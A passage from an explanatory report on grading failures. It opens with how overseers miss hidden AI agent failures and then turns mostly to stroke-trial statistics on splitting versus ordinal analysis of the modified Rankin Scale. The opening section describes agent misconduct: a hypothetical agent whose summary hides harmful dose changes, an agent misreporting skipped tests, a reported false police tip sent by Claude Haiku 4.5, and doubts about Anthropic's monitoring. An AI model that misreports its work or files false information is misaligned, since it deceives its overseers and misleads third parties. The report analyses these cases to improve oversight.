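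- **Severe and hidden.** A hospital asks an agent to speed up the software that calculates drug doses. The agent changes how the program rounds numbers, and a few patients get dangerous doses. The software still passes all its tests. An overseer who knew about the doses would grade this a 10, but one who reads only the agent's summary sees a successful job and gives it a 1.
- **Mild and visible.** An agent misspells the company's name on its home page, and customers complain within the hour. Overseers may disagree over whether this is a 2 or a 3, but they all know about it.
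- **Mild and hidden.** An agent reports that it ran every test, although it skipped one that had no bearing on the task. Nobody is harmed and nobody is likely to check. The case is still worth finding, because an agent that misreports a harmless omission may also misreport a dangerous one.

If researchers build a test set from incidents that somebody has already noticed, it will contain many visible failures and few hidden ones. Such a test measures how well overseers grade failures, but says little about how many they notice. The share of severe failures that end up with a severe grade is

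share noticed × share of those noticed that get a severe grade

Suppose agents cause 100 severe failures, of which 60 are visible and 40 hidden. Overseers notice 95% of the visible ones and 10% of the hidden ones, for a total of 61. If they grade 95% of those as severe, only 58 of the 100 failures get a severe grade. A study of the 61 noticed failures would report 95% accuracy, and would do so even if overseers had noticed none of the hidden ones.

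Planted failures are a better test of whether overseers notice problems, but only if the overseers get no hint about what to look for. Apollo's judges had to find the inserted failure themselves, but they were told what kind it was, and Bloom's judge is told which behaviour to score. An overseer of everyday work usually has no such information. A developer could run a more realistic test by planting failures in ordinary work without telling the overseers. It could also thoroughly investigate a random sample of the runs graded harmless.

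In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health's explanation cited the patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing breathing, but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. The tool identified the warning sign but misjudged how serious it was, so better detection would not have prevented the error.

The same study also found a failure of detection. ChatGPT Health can show a banner that directs people to a suicide crisis line. The researchers tested it with 14 vignettes about patients who had suicidal thoughts. Every patient described the danger openly, but the banner appeared in only 41 of 224 answers. The researchers describe its behaviour as inverted, because it appeared more often for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had. With so few scenarios, the inversion could be chance.

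### The false police tip and METR's review

A case from Anthropic shows how long a less severe failure can go unnoticed. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anderson (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that the model filled in a form saying it might have information about one of the killings.

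Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about Claude's false homicide tip on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

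The incident was not a catastrophe, and the tip ended up marked as spam. An overseer who considers only the outcome could reasonably give it a 3, while one who considers the risk of misleading a murder investigation could reasonably give it a 7. But nobody graded the case for weeks, because nobody had noticed it. Sending a web form doesn't cause an outage, so no customer was likely to complain.

A single missed incident can't show how many others Anthropic has missed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, addressed the wider problem in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards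 or alignment training.

METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that the public version left out, METR also believed that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. These doubts are largely about failures that Anthropic might never have seen, so closer agreement on how to grade known incidents would do little to resolve them.

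## The stroke-trial dispute over splitting the scale or using all of it

After raters have graded every patient in a stroke trial, researchers must choose how to compare the treated and control groups. They can dichotomise the mRS and compare the shares of patients with good outcomes, or do an ordinal analysis, which compares the groups across all seven grades. This choice has sometimes determined whether a treatment appeared to work.

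### Trials whose result depended on the analysis

The field's best-known success, the NINDS trial (1995), split the scale. It gave 624 patients either alteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, or a placebo within three hours of a stroke. The researchers counted an mRS score of 0 or 1 as a good outcome and, as Taylor-Rowan and colleagues note, assessed the mRS together with three other scales. In the second part of the trial, alteplase reduced the share of patients with scores above 1 by 13 percentage points, according to *Can we improve the statistical analysis of stroke trials?* (Bath, Gray and colleagues, 2007). Alteplase became the first drug that the US Food and Drug Administration approved for strokes caused by a blocked artery.

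ECASS II tested alteplase in a trial of 800 patients, using the same split, and found no significant benefit. When the researchers moved the cut point by one grade, so that a 2 also counted as good, the benefit became significant. *Statistical Analysis of the Primary Outcome in Acute Stroke Trials* (Bath, Lees and colleagues, 2012) uses ECASS II as one of four examples of how much the analysis can matter.

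| Trial | Treatment | Result with a split | Result with an analysis that uses the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECASS I | Alteplase | Benefit (0–1 counted as good) | No significant effect on the median |
| ECASS II | Alteplase | No significant effect (0–1), benefit (0–2) | Benefit |
| International Stroke Trial | Aspirin | No significant effect | Benefit |
| STIPAS | Tirilazad | No significant effect | Harm |

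Three of the four trials favour ordinal analysis, while ECASS I favours splitting the scale. The aspirin result also became significant once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, so splitting the scale was not the only reason for missing the benefit.

Researchers ran most of these reanalyses after seeing the first result. With six possible cut points and several ordinal tests to choose from, they had many chances to find a statistically significant result. The reversals show that a trial's result can depend on the choice of analysis, but they can't establish which analysis is right.

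A closer comparison of the two alteplase trials also shows only a modest advantage for ordinal analysis. The odds of a good outcome are the share of patients who have one divided by the share who don't, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. An ordinal test gives odds ratios in favour of alteplase of 1.6 for NINDS and 1.3 for ECASS II, both significant. Counting grades 0 to 2 as a good outcome gives 1.6 and 1.5. The ECASS II result therefore becomes significant with either the ordinal test or a better cut point.

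SAINT I (2006) tested NXY-059, a drug meant to protect brain cells, and found a benefit using ordinal analysis, which compared the groups over the whole mRS. The odds ratio for a worse outcome was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99), where 1 would mean no effect. SAINT II then tested the drug on a larger group of 3,306 patients and found no benefit.

SAINT I and SAINT II both used an ordinal test, but SAINT II did not confirm SAINT I's positive result. This weakens the argument sceptics can make from SAINT I, that ordinal analysis finds effects that aren't there. The upper limit of SAINT I's confidence interval was 0.99, which is weak evidence under any analysis. Mandava and colleagues later recalculated how many patients SAINT I would have needed to allow for rater error.

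### Proportional odds and the size of a trial

Most ordinal analyses summarize the treatment's effect across the whole scale with one odds ratio. This assumes proportional odds, meaning that the treatment multiplies the odds of a better outcome by the same factor at every cut point. In an invented example, a quarter of the control group falls in each of four grades, and the treatment multiplies the odds by 1.5 at every cut point.

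| Grades counted as good | Control group | Treated group | Odds, control | Odds, treated | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best grade only | 25% | 33% | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| Best two grades | 50% | 60% | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.5 |
| Best three grades | 75% | 82% | 3.00 | 4.50 | 1.5 |

The share of good outcomes rises by 8, 10 or 7 percentage points depending on the cut point, but the odds ratio is 1.5 at all three. An ordinal analysis can therefore pool the evidence from them into one estimate.

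In 1993, John Whitehead published a formula for the number of patients such a trial needs in each arm:

n = 6(z₁₋α/2 + z₁₋β)² / [(ln OR)²(1 − Σp̄ᵢ³)]

Here α is the accepted risk of a false positive, and 1 − β is the power, the chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For the usual α of 0.05 and a power of 80%, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84. OR is the common odds ratio, and p̄ᵢ is the share of patients in grade i, averaged over the two arms.

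The grades affect the required sample size only through the last bracket. If k grades are equally common, Σp̄ᵢ³ is k × (1/k)³, or 1/k², so the bracket is 0.75 for two grades and 0.972 for six. Going from two equally common grades to six cuts the required sample by 23%, because 0.75 / 0.972 is 0.77.

Most of that saving comes from adding a third grade. Going from two equal grades to three cuts the sample by 16%, and no number of grades can cut it by more than 25%. A lopsided two-way split needs a much larger sample than an even one. If 20% of patients fall on one side of the cut point and 80% on the other, the bracket is only 0.48, and six equal grades would need about half as many patients.

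In their 2012 review, Bath and colleagues calculated how many patients a trial of a hypothetical brain-protecting drug would need, assuming an odds ratio of 0.75 for a worse outcome and 90% power. A trial using an ordinal analysis would need 1,566 patients in total. A trial that split the scale would need 1,972 if it counted grades 0 to 3 as good, but 2,882 if it counted only 0 and 1.

The researchers running PASS, a trial of preventive antibiotics after stroke, had planned to recruit 3,200 patients and compare the shares of favourable outcomes. According to *Update on the Preventive Antibiotics in Stroke Study (PASS)*, they switched to an ordinal analysis during the trial, which let them reduce the target by 20%, to 2,550, while assuming the same odds ratio.

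In the 2007 paper, Bath and colleagues argued that stroke trials had been too small, so researchers should use the gain to increase statistical power rather than to reduce the sample size.

### The evidence for keeping all the grades

The formula assumes that treatments shift patients along the whole scale. To find out which analysis works best on real data, the Optimising Analysis of Stroke Trials (OAST) Collaboration, led by Bath and colleagues, collected results from 47 trials with 54,173 patients. Some trials compared several treatments, which gave 55 datasets. The researchers ran up to 16 statistical tests on each dataset and ranked the tests by how strong an effect each showed.

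Proportional odds regression on all the grades had the best average rank, at 6.1. Splitting between good and poor outcomes came tenth, at 8.9, and splitting between excellent outcomes and the rest came eleventh, at 9.2. The effect was significant in 14 of 54 datasets (25.9%) with the regression, compared with 5 (9.3%) with the excellent-outcome split.

A test could rank highly by finding effects too easily. To check for this, the researchers used data from three trials to generate 1,000 datasets in which any difference between the groups was due to chance. The top tests did not produce too many false positives.

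The OAST trials were not a random sample, however. The researchers included treatments only if a trial or a meta-analysis had found benefit or harm, and they could not get data for 16 eligible trials or interventions. Leaving out ineffective treatments makes sense in a study of power, but it makes the ranking of the tests depend on the kinds of effect the remaining treatments had. Fewer than half of the trials used the mRS, and even the best test found a significant effect in only about a quarter of the datasets.

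CRASH, a trial of 10,008 patients with head injuries, shows both the strength and the limits of ordinal analysis. It found that corticosteroids, which doctors had hoped would reduce damage, increased deaths. In *The added value of ordinal analysis in clinical trials*, Roozenbeek, Lingsma and colleagues (2011) reanalysed the outcomes of 9,554 patients six months after injury, measured on the Glasgow Outcome Scale, which runs from death to good recovery. Odds ratios above 1 mean that the drugs did harm.

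| Analysis | Odds ratio (95% interval) | P-value |
|---|---|---|
| Split: good recovery or not | 1.12 (1.01–1.23) | 0.024 |
| Split: favourable or unfavourable | 1.09 (0.98–1.21) | 0.096 |
| Split: alive or dead | 1.27 (1.13–1.43) | < 0.0001 |
| Ordinal, with proportional odds | 1.15 (1.06–1.25) | 0.0007 |

The conventional split between favourable and unfavourable outcomes missed the harm. Ordinal analysis detected it clearly, but splitting the scale between death and survival gave the strongest result. The harm was concentrated at the fatal end of the scale, so the odds were not proportional, which Roozenbeek and colleagues confirmed with a formal test.

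Unlike the CRASH reanalysis, SCAST used an ordinal analysis as its main test from the outset. The trial tested candesartan, a blood pressure drug, on 2,029 stroke patients. The odds ratio for a worse outcome was 1.17, with a confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.38, which suggested harm. In *Efficiency gains resulting from the ordinal analysis of a functional outcome scale*, Murray, Sandset and colleagues (2011) calculated that using the ordinal analysis was equivalent to more than doubling the sample. This gain is far larger than the 23% in Whitehead's formula would suggest. A lopsided split may explain some of the difference, and so may chance, since a single trial's results can favour either analysis. The SCAST researchers completed the analysis plan only shortly before they closed the database.

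### Which version predicts the next five years

All of this evidence concerns statistical power. Ganesh, Luengo-Fernandez and colleagues (2018), in *Ordinal vs dichotomous analyses of modified Rankin Scale, 5-year outcome, and cost*, asked whether patients whose grades a split lumps together have different long-term outcomes. They followed 1,607 patients in Oxfordshire after an ischaemic stroke (one caused by a blocked artery). Within three months, 181 had died. For the survivors, they tested how well the three-month mRS grade predicted disability, death and the cost of care over five years.

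They found differences across the scale, though not always between neighbouring grades. Within a year, 2.5% of patients with grades 0 to 2 had died, compared with 11% at grade 3, 23% at grade 4 and 41% at grade 5. Grades 1 and 2 had similar death rates at first, but after five years 19% of patients at grade 1 and 28% at grade 2 had died. Counting grades 0 to 2 as good hides this difference, while counting only 0 and 1 as good hides the much larger one between grades 2 and 3.

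The full scale predicted all these outcomes better than either split did, but the gain was small. *Lump or Split?*, an editorial on the study by Maguire and Attia, gives the figures for death within five years. Predictive accuracy, the chance that a patient who died had a higher predicted risk than one who survived, was 0.80 with age and sex alone. Adding the mRS raised it to 0.82 with grades 0 and 1 counted as good, 0.83 with grades 0 to 2 counted as good, and 0.84 with all the grades.

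Maguire and Attia's main concern is circularity. Ganesh and colleagues defined disability at five years by the mRS, so they used the scale to predict itself. The mRS also has a grade for death, which makes it a poor independent predictor of death. Leaving out patients who had died by three months deals with the second problem, and the results for later deaths and costs do not depend on a second mRS rating. The disability results remain open to the objection, especially because the assessors could see each patient's earlier grades.

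Predicting a patient's future also differs from detecting a treatment effect. Six grades contain all the information in two groups, so they should predict at least as well unless the model fits noise. Ganesh and colleagues guarded against this by testing each model on patients who were not in its training data. Their six-grade model treated the grades as separate categories and did not assume proportional odds. The study is therefore good evidence that the grades carry information, but it doesn't show that a proportional odds analysis uses that information well. If anything, the uneven gaps between grades support giving the grades different weights.

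Ganesh and colleagues raise a more practical objection to splitting. Someone who already had an mRS score of 2 before the stroke can hardly end up with a 0 or 1, so trials that count only those grades as good outcomes often exclude such patients. In Oxfordshire, this would have excluded 30.5% of three-month survivors, disproportionately women, older people and people from poorer areas. An ordinal analysis can include them because it counts grade 3 as a better outcome than grade 4.

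### The case for splitting

Splitting the scale gives a result that patients and doctors can understand, such as "thirteen more patients in every hundred had little or no disability", whereas "the common odds ratio was 1.6" needs explaining. Researchers often convert results into the number needed to treat, which is how many patients must receive a treatment for one of them to benefit. For alteplase, Bath and colleagues give about 8 with a split and 3 to 4 with all seven grades. The second figure looks better only because it counts an improvement of any size as a benefit. A reader who doesn't know which definition of benefit the researchers used could easily misjudge the drug.

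This argument concerns reporting more than testing. Researchers can use all the grades to test the treatment, then report the share of patients at each grade, which anyone can understand. Bath and colleagues also suggest that patients would prefer a trial that detects an effective treatment to one whose result is easy to explain.

A more serious objection is that a common odds ratio can hide opposite effects. Suppose again that a quarter of the control group falls in each of four grades. The treated group has 35% in the best grade, 15% in each of the two middle grades and 35% in the worst. The odds ratios for a better outcome at the three cut points are 1.6, 1.0 and 0.6. The benefits and harms cancel out, so an ordinal analysis finds no effect, although the treatment has greatly changed patients' outcomes.

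MDedge's *Expanded Window of Stroke Thrombectomy With Simpler Imaging* describes a similar case in a trial of thrombectomy, the removal of a clot through a catheter. The procedure increased the chance of an mRS score from 0 to 3, but scores of 5 and 6 also increased, though not significantly. The researchers concluded that they could not calculate a common odds ratio, their primary outcome, so they relied on secondary outcomes, including a significant increase in scores from 0 to 2.

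Splitting the scale did not remove the problem in that trial, because it gave a clear result for good outcomes but left out the possible increase in deaths and severe disability. In the invented example, a researcher finds a benefit by splitting off the best grade and harm by splitting off the worst. Both results are correct, but neither adequately summarizes the treatment's effect.

Long, de Ruiter and colleagues (2024), in *Opportunities for more powerful statistical analyses of ordinal scales*, distinguish two ways odds can fail to be proportional. If the odds ratios differ in size but not in direction, they consider the common odds ratio a fair summary as long as researchers also report the odds ratio at each cut point. If the odds ratios differ in direction, any single number will be misleading. Their example is RESCUEicp, a trial of removing part of the skull to relieve pressure after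 a head injury. The operation reduced deaths, but it left more patients in a vegetative state, and fewer made a good recovery. The trial's researchers reported the percentages at each grade.

Detectable violations of proportional odds seem fairly uncommon. The assumption failed in 8 of the 55 OAST datasets. However, the test can easily miss a violation in a small trial, so a pass is only weak evidence that the odds are proportional.

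### Treatments that act at one transition

A split can also have far more power than an ordinal analysis. The same control group has 25% of patients in each of four grades. If a treatment moves 10 percentage points of patients from the worst grade to the next, the treated group has 25%, 25%, 35% and 15%, from best to worst. Splitting the worst grade from the other three compares 25% with 15%, and about 250 patients per arm give 80% power to detect that difference.

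A rank test, which uses the order of all the grades, has a much smaller difference to detect. If we pick one treated patient and one control patient at random, the treated patient has the better grade 52.5% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% if the treatment did nothing. Detecting that difference takes about 1,950 patients per arm, nearly eight times as many.

The table gives the approximate number of patients per arm needed for 80% power, for this treatment and for the earlier one, which had an odds ratio of 1.5 at every cut point.

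| Analysis | Odds ratio of 1.5 everywhere | Worst grade to the next only |
|---|---|---|
| Split below the best grade | 470 | No difference to detect |
| Split in the middle | 390 | No difference to detect |
| Split above the worst grade | 570 | 250 |
| All four grades | 310 | 1,950 |

If the treatment shifts everyone along the scale, the ordinal analysis needs 80 fewer patients per arm than the best split and 260 fewer than the worst. If the treatment acts at only one transition, splitting the scale there needs 1,700 fewer patients per arm than the ordinal analysis, but the other two splits would miss the effect in a trial of any size. The choice of analysis therefore depends on how well researchers can predict where a treatment will act.

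Jeffrey Saver and Jeffrey Gornbein reached a similar conclusion in 2009 after comparing the two approaches across many acute stroke trials. Ordinal analysis was more efficient when effects were modest and spread over the scale, or when researchers could not confidently predict their pattern. Splitting the scale was more efficient when the effect was concentrated at one transition that researchers could specify in advance.

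Some treatments do fit that description. After a very large stroke, the brain can swell dangerously, and surgeons may remove part of the skull to make room. This operation, hemicraniectomy, saves many patients but rarely restores them to full health. It reduced the share of patients with an mRS score of 5 or 6 by 43 percentage points, according to the figures in Bath and colleagues' review. By contrast, ECASS II failed with its planned split, which shows how easily researchers can choose the wrong cut point, even for a drug tested in an earlier trial.

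Roozenbeek and colleagues are more optimistic about ordinal analysis. They report that, in an earlier simulation of a treatment that affected only deaths, ordinal analysis still had more power than a split between life and death. The example shows that this isn't always true. One reason for the difference may be where the rescued patients end up. If the 10 points are spread evenly over the three better grades instead of all going to the next one, the rank test needs about 490 patients per arm instead of 1,950, which is still about twice the 250 needed for the split.

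### The sliding dichotomy

A fixed cut point sets the same standard for every patient, however ill they were at the start. If the cut point is between grades 2 and 3, someone with a mild stroke will probably reach grade 2 without treatment, and someone with a devastating stroke probably won't reach it even with treatment. Researchers therefore learn little about the treatment from either patient.

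A sliding dichotomy sets a different cut point for each group of patients according to their prognosis. AbESTT-II, a trial of the anti-clotting drug abciximab, used the NIHSS, on which higher scores mean a more severe stroke:

| NIHSS score at the start | mRS score counted as a good outcome |
|---|---|
| 4–7 | 0 |
| 8–14 | 0–1 |
| 15–22 | 0–2 |

The researchers then compare the share of good outcomes in the two arms, as they would with an ordinary split. The result shows whether treated patients did better than expected more often than control patients did.

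In CRASH, this method gave slightly stronger evidence of harm than the proportional odds analysis did. Roozenbeek and colleagues divided the patients into three equal groups by prognosis. Success meant a good recovery for the group with the best prognosis, avoiding severe disability for the middle group, and survival for the group with the worst prognosis. The pooled odds ratio was 1.19 (P = 0.0002). The odds ratios for the three groups were 1.22, 1.06 and 1.28, which also showed where the harm was concentrated.

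The sliding dichotomy still discards information, because it reduces each patient's outcome to a yes or no. Bath and colleagues cite a comparison across several head injury trials in which the sliding dichotomy was less efficient than ordinal analysis. The method also requires a reliable way to predict outcomes before the trial begins. Its successes can be hard to interpret, because a patient who ends up at grade 4 may count as a success but still need to live in an institution.

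*Trichotomous prognosis-based outcome analysis* (2013) proposes a related method with three outcome groups instead of two. It argues that the single odds ratio from standard ordinal analysis can hide differences in how patients with good and bad prognoses respond to treatment.

### Howard's assumption-free method

In 2012, George Howard and others proposed an ordinal analysis that does not assume proportional odds. It compares treated patients with control patients in pairs and records which patient had the better grade. Researchers then use a permutation test to check whether the treated group's lead could be due to chance. They shuffle the labels "treated" and "control" many times and count how often the shuffled data give a lead at least as large.

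For the treatment that acts only at the worst grade, the treated patient does better in 40% of pairs and worse in 35%, and the two tie in 25%. A doctor can explain this comparison to a patient more easily than a common odds ratio, and it is accurate whatever the pattern of the effect.

The original method took a lot of computing and gave no confidence interval, so other researchers developed versions that express the result as odds. One of these, the win odds, splits the ties evenly. In the example, they are 52.5 to 47.5, or about 1.11.

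Dropping the assumption makes the result easier to interpret, but it doesn't make the test more powerful. Long and colleagues point out that the proportional odds model and the Mann–Whitney test, the rank test behind the win odds, almost always agree on whether an effect is significant. A trial that used pairs would therefore still need close to 1,950 patients per arm to detect the effect at the worst grade. Comparing pairs also can't detect that a treatment helps some patients and harms as many others. If 35% of treated patients are in the best grade and 35% are in the worst, wins and losses are equal.

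### What recent trials do

The OAST results did not change practice quickly. Of the 42 trials from 2007 to 2014 that Nunn and colleagues reviewed, only eight used an ordinal method as their main analysis. Researchers evidently knew about ordinal methods, since 12 trials used one as a secondary analysis. Nunn and colleagues suggest that regulators were partly responsible, because the FDA had only recently begun to accept analyses that didn't split the scale. Trials that did split it used different cut points. Ten counted scores of 0 and 1 as a good outcome, and ten counted 0 to 2.

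More recent trials appear to have moved towards ordinal analysis. Long and colleagues reviewed 70 trials in stroke and four other acute neurological conditions, published between 2015 and 2023. In 46 (66%), the researchers kept the order of the grades, while in 22 (31%) they only split the scale. Among the 36 stroke trials, 29 kept the order.

These figures exaggerate the change because the two reviews counted differently. Nunn and colleagues looked at each trial's main analysis, while Long and colleagues counted a trial as ordinal if it used an ordinal method in any analysis, even a supplementary one. Their percentages imply that only about 14 of the 39 ordinal scales used as primary outcomes had a main analysis that used the order. That figure covers all five conditions, and the share may be higher for stroke alone.

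Many researchers who use proportional odds don't report whether the assumption holds. Long and colleagues found no mention of it for 23 of the 37 models in their sample. Researchers published two more models even though the assumption had failed. In six other cases, they planned a proportional odds analysis but replaced it when the assumption failed. They used the win odds in three cases, a test that ignores the order of the grades in two, and a split scale in one.

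## How misgrading changes the choice between two groups and many grades

Power calculations usually treat every recorded grade as correct, although two clinicians who grade the same stroke patient disagree about a third of the time. In 2013, Mandava and colleagues argued that this makes ordinal analysis look better than it is, because a rater choosing among seven grades can make more kinds of error than one who only separates good outcomes from bad. European regulators had already advised researchers to analyse the full scale, largely on the basis of calculations that ignored rater error. If the argument is right, it applies even more strongly to an overseer who scores AI behaviour from 1 to 10.

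### The error rate of each analysis

Mandava and colleagues collected 35 randomised stroke trials with 38 control arms. For each arm, they simulated 10,000 patients with mRS grades in the proportions the trial had reported. They then regraded every patient using a confusion matrix, a table that shows how often cases of each grade receive each recorded grade. The matrix came from the grades given by van Swieten's pairs of physicians, with death assumed to be always graded correctly. A patient with a grade of 2 might keep it or be regraded as a 1 or a 3.

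On the full scale, any change of grade counted as an error. With grades merged into groups, a change counted only if it moved the patient into a different group.

| Groups | Mean error rate |
|---|---|
| All seven grades | 26.1% |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4–6 | 22.5% |
| 0–2, 3–4, 5–6 | 12.6% |
| 0–1, 2–4, 5–6 | 10.3% |
| 0–2, 3–6 | 9.0% |
| 0–3, 4–6 | 7.8% |
| 0–1, 2–6 | 6.8% |
| 0–4, 5–6 | 3.5% |

The full-scale error rate varied widely between trials. It was 7.8% in DECIMAL, a trial of surgery after very large strokes, where most of the control patients had died. It was 44.4% in a trial of the antibiotic minocycline, where 81% of control patients had grades from 2 to 4. When Mandava and colleagues repeated the calculation, the rates rose with the less favourable matrix from Wilson's study and fell with the matrix for Wilson's structured interview. The full scale had more errors than any split in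 both cases.

They also examined SAINT I, which found a benefit from NXY-059 that the larger SAINT II trial failed to confirm. They calculated that, to allow for misgrading, SAINT I's ordinal analysis would have needed 1,070 patients per arm, 24% more than the 861 it had. They suggest that this shortfall may explain why the two trials disagreed, but acknowledge that they can't prove it.

Mandava and colleagues conclude that outcomes split into two groups are more reliable, and that researchers who prefer ordinal analysis should allow for misgrading when they choose a sample size. They concede that the split with the fewest errors isn't always the best. In a trial of mild strokes, separating grades 0–4 from 5–6 would produce few errors but miss any improvement among the best outcomes. They add that van Swieten's 34 neurologists and residents may not resemble the raters in an international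 trial.

### Why a lower error rate is not a better analysis

Merging grades can never raise the error rate. Correct grades stay correct, and some wrong grades become correct, because a 2 recorded as a 3 is no longer an error once 2 and 3 belong to the same group. Merging all seven grades into one would reduce the error rate to zero, but the grades would no longer distinguish between failures of different severity.

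The full scale has a high error rate because misgrading across any of its cut points counts as an error. The rates for the four splits in the table add up to 27.1%, close to the full scale's 26.1%. The two figures differ because the sum leaves out the cut point between 0 and 1 and counts a two-grade error twice.

A split between grades can have a low error rate and still be of little use in a trial. In the control arms of DECIMAL and DESTINY, two trials of hemicraniectomy, the split between grades 1 and 2 had an error rate of 0%, evidently because no patient had a grade close enough to the cut point to be put on the wrong side of it by mistake. But hemicraniectomy rarely restores patients to full health, so a trial that used this split would have had almost no benefit to detect.

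Power matters most to a researcher, or equivalently the number of patients each analysis needs when the same grading errors affect both. Mandava and colleagues adjusted the sample size for these errors in the ordinal analysis but not in the two-group analysis, so their figures can't be used to tell which analysis is less affected.

### The same errors in both analyses

To test both analyses, suppose that raters make mistakes in the earlier example, where each of the four grades holds a quarter of the control group and the odds ratio is 1.5 at every cut point. They record the two end grades correctly 90% of the time and otherwise choose the neighbouring grade. They record the two inner grades correctly only 60% of the time, and put 20% of those patients in each neighbouring grade.

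In the control group, raters misgrade 10% of the patients in the end grades and 40% of those in the inner grades, or 25% overall. If the scale is split in the middle into two groups, a patient ends up in the wrong group only when a rater confuses the second grade with the third. Raters do this for 20% of the patients in those two grades, or 10% of the control group.

| Grade | Control, true | Control, recorded | Treated, true | Treated, recorded |
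|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 25.0% | 27.5% | 33.3% | 35.3% |
| Second | 25.0% | 22.5% | 26.7% | 23.7% |
| Third | 25.0% | 22.5% | 21.8% | 20.2% |
| Worst | 25.0% | 27.5% | 18.2% | 20.7% |

In the control group, misgrading moves as many patients out of the best two grades as into them, so the share in those grades stays at 50%. In the treated group, it moves 5.3% of all treated patients out of the best two grades and 4.4% into them, so the share falls from 60% to 59%. The odds ratio falls from 1.5 to about 1.44 at all three cut points, so both analyses have a smaller effect to detect.

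The next table gives the number of patients per arm for 80% power, using Whitehead's formula throughout.

| Analysis | Error rate | Patients per arm, no errors | Patients per arm, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four grades | 25% | 306 | 375 |
| Split in the middle | 10% | 386 | 475 |
| Split below the best grade | 7.5% | 462 | 545 |
| Split above the worst grade | 7.5% | 564 | 620 |

The ordinal analysis has the highest error rate but needs the fewest patients, while the two analyses with the lowest error rates need the most. Misgrading raises the required sample by 22% for the ordinal analysis and 23% for the middle split, so the ordinal analysis still needs about a fifth fewer patients. Even with raters who make these errors, it needs fewer patients than the middle split would need with perfect raters.

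A seven-grade result holds more information than a two-group result, which leaves more room for error. To allow for this, Mandava and colleagues divided each error rate by the information in the result, measured in bits, and the full scale still had more error per bit. In the example, four equally common grades hold two bits and an even split holds one, so the full scale again has more error per bit, at 12.5% against 10%. Even so, a trial using the full scale needs 100 fewer patients per arm.

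It is more useful to measure how much information the recorded result gives about the patient's true grade. In the control group, the recorded grade gives about 1.07 bits, and the recorded side of the middle split gives 0.64 bits. Merging recorded grades can never increase this information, according to the same theory that Mandava and colleagues used. *Role of the Proportional Odds Assumption for the Analysis of Ordinal Outcomes* argues similarly, without the mathematics, that a split loses information whatever the treatment does, because nobody can recover the original grades from it.

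### How much misgrading explains about SAINT I

The 24% shortfall in SAINT I combines the effect of misgrading with a shortfall that would have existed anyway, as SAINT II shows. When Mandava and colleagues applied the same method to SAINT II, they calculated that it needed 1,665 patients per arm, only 2.7% more than the 1,621 in its placebo arm.

Whitehead's formula can show how much of the gap comes from misgrading. SAINT II's researchers assumed an odds ratio of 1.2 and wanted 80% power. With perfect raters and six equally common grades (SAINT I merged grades 5 and 6), they would have needed about 1,460 patients per arm. SAINT I's researchers assumed an odds ratio of 1.3 and wanted higher power. If they wanted 90%, they would have needed about 940 per arm under the same conditions. Misgrading adds about 14% to the number of patients needed in each trial, or less if some grades were more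 common than others. The rest of SAINT I's gap is there because the trial had fewer patients than the formula requires even with perfect raters.

Misgrading that is equal in both arms doesn't make an ineffective drug more likely to look effective, and neither does a small sample. If NXY-059 does nothing, the true grades in the two arms differ only by chance. If raters make the same errors in both arms, the recorded grades also differ only by chance, so a test designed to give 5% false positives will still give 5%.

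Low power increases the share of positive results that are false, because it reduces the number of true ones. On the assumptions above, misgrading lowered SAINT I's power from about 87% to 83%. If one in ten of the drugs tested works, that loss of power would raise the share of apparent benefits that are false only from 20.5% to 21.4%. Misgrading is therefore a poor explanation for the conflict between the two trials. Chance is a better one, since SAINT I's confidence interval only just excluded no effect.

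Even the 14% may be too high, because disagreement between two fallible raters overstates how often either one is wrong. The physicians in van Swieten's study disagreed about 35% of patients. If both were equally accurate, erred independently and never missed by more than one grade, each would have been wrong about 21% of patients. Shared mistakes lower the estimate, because the matrix counts them as correct.

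The calculation may also count some errors twice. The placebo results from SAINT I were recorded grades, so they already contained misgrading before Mandava and colleagues applied the matrix. The assumed odds ratio would have the same problem if researchers had based it on earlier trials, since misgrading would already have shrunk the effects measured in those trials.

### Whitehead's warning about a 20% error

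Mandava and colleagues also cite a more alarming figure from Whitehead, who calculated that a uniform error of 20% on a four-grade scale raises the required sample by more than 60%. This figure compares ordinal analysis with and without errors. It doesn't show that a split into two groups would do better, because the same errors would also increase the number of patients a split needs.

The size of the increase depends heavily on which wrong grades the raters choose. University of Virginia Library's *Power and Sample Size Calculations for Ordered Categorical Data* works through an example from Whitehead's paper in which a doctor grades patients as very good, good, moderate or poor. In the control group, 20% are graded very good, 50% good, 20% moderate and 10% poor. The treatment raises the share graded good or better from 70% to 85%, and an ordinal analysis needs 187 patients in total for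 90% power.

Suppose the doctor misgrades 20% of the patients in every grade. If all the errors go to neighbouring grades, the number of patients needed with all four grades rises by almost 40%, to about 260. If the errors are spread evenly over the other three grades, it more than doubles. Stroke raters are much closer to the first case, since 32 of the 35 disagreements in van Swieten's study were by one grade. The best two-group split needs about 375 patients with those neighbouring errors, and about 260 even with no errors.

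### Trials that regraded their patients

Some trials have two sets of grades for the same patients, so researchers can check how much misgrading changes the result. *Impact of central adjudication of the score on the modified Rankin Scale* gives both an ordinal analysis and a two-group split for the three drugs in PRECIOUS. The odds ratios below are for a worse outcome in the ordinal analysis and for a grade from 3 to 6 in the split.

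| Drug | Ordinal, local raters | Ordinal, central panel | Split, local raters | Split, central panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceftriaxone | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
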